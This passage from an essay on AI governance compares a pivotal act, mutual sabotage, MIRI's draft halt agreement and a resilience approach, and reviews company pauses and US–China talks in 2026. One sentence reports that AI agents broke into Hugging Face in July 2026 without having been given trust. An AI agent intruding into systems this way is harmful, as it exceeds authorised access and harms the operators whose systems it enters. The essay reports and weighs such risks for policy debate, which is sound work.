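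*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both sides down, but doubts that it would stay stable. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Engineers can restart a training run ruined by hacking, but a missile strike would be much harder to reverse because it could start a war between nuclear powers that nobody could be sure of stopping.

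### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the search for a decisive turn. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread gradually through society as earlier technologies did, and that people will remain in control of it. They want governments to prepare for shocks rather than limit who can have powerful AI.

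Part of their argument is that a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. Research might settle the question, as further measurements did for an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Until then, they say, estimates of the risk from AI are personal judgements that vary enormously and are not based on any record of similar events. MIRI's draft relies on such an estimate when it argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt.

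Narayanan and Kapoor would leave control with the people and companies that use AI, and shift it towards developers and governments only when necessary. They would strengthen defences where an attack does its damage. Email filters and secure browsers stop fraudulent messages whoever wrote them, and checks on the sale of dangerous materials work against terrorists whether or not they use AI. Many of their policies, such as protecting whistleblowers and reporting accidents, would help on almost any view of AI, and a supporter of a halt could accept them now.

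Narayanan and Kapoor agree with MIRI that advanced AI keeps getting cheaper to build. MIRI concludes that governments must restrict research before the cost falls too far, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not begin restricting it, because enforcement would have to become ever more draconian. Each side has identified a real problem with the other's plan. To enforce a ban that depends on stopping new ideas, governments would have to watch the people who might have them. Without such a ban, the number of people able to build a dangerous system will grow.

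The essay admits that some of its proposals could make a superintelligence harder to control. These include encouraging competition, spreading authority among several regulators and releasing open models, which anybody can download and run. It recommends pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course would be harder with open models than with subsidies or regulations, which a government can repeal, because nobody can recall a model from everyone who has copied it.

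Narayanan and Kapoor also expect an AI to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without first being given that trust. Still, the damage was limited and investigators could reconstruct what happened, which is roughly how a resilient society should cope with an accident. A supporter of a halt would answer that the agents were too weak to do anything worse.

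The resilience view restricts people least, but it may still impose a risk on them. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, a company that trains a superintelligence risks the lives of people who never agreed to the risk and can't opt out. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero will see only the restrictions as an imposition.

### What companies and governments agreed to in 2026

The events of 2026 provide some evidence on whether many parties can slow AI development together. A letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Neither had legal force. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate globally. A company could take only the first of these steps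 on its own, and Amodei committed Anthropic to it whatever others did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this commitment. Mark Zuckerberg, according to ETV Bharat, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

The companies also paused some of their own work after the summer's incidents. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It had resumed training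 by mid-November. These pauses delayed the companies' work, so they were more than gestures. But each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and no competitor had to do the same.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. A company that breaks its promises risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

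The talks between the United States and China matter more for MIRI's plan, because they involve the two governments that would run it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that they would hold their first meeting by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

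Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously. China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

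None of this limits how powerful an AI either country may build. It does resemble the beginning of the staged plan that Scher and colleagues recommend, which starts with confidence-building and information sharing and reaches a halt only later. Early arms control also began with modest steps, including the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. But modest steps may not lead to larger ones, and what the two governments have agreed to so far doesn't require either to give up its place in the race.

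### Who consents and who is made to comply

The table compares the proposals with a pivotal act. Its entries are judgements based on the texts, and the entry for Critch is the least certain because he left so much unspecified.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who can refuse | Who monitors | Whether it can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | One team | Nobody outside it | The team and its AI | Only if the team allows it |
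| Pivotal process | Many states and companies | Each of them, if the rest tolerate gaps | Not specified | Part by part |
| MIRI's draft agreement | The United States and China | Either of the two; others risk sanctions or attack | Technical staff and intelligence services | Yes, if both agree |
| Mutual sabotage | Each superpower, about its rivals | Only a state that can retaliate | Intelligence services | A lost training run, but not a war |
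| Resilience | Many regulators, companies and users | Most people, but nobody can opt out of the risk | Many bodies | Most policies, but not the release of an open model |

By this comparison, resilience and the voluntary steps of 2026 come closest to gaining consent, largely because they require little of anyone. Critch's process can also gain consent, but only from those who take part. If its members then forced the emitters on a country that had refused them, the group would be doing what Critch objects to when a single laboratory does it.

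MIRI's agreement and mutual sabotage mainly enlarge the group that imposes its will on others. Under the agreement, two governments and their allies would compel the rest, and under mutual sabotage each superpower would threaten the other. The head of an AI company in a country that had refused to sign might object to a coalition's airstrike at least as much as to sabotage by a rival firm. The coalition also would not represent everyone in its own countries, since China's government does not have to win elections and an American president can agree to things that nearly half the voters oppose.

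Widening the group still has advantages that a team acting alone lacks. Under the draft agreement, the council could act only if two rivals with different information and interests both agreed. The rules would be public, and the council could correct a mistaken limit at its next meeting. However, one stubborn government could block a good agreement, and negotiations might take longer than the danger allows. Anyone who insists on a halt without gaps has to accept that someone will coerce the last holdouts, and the draft agreement at least specifies who would do it and on what grounds.
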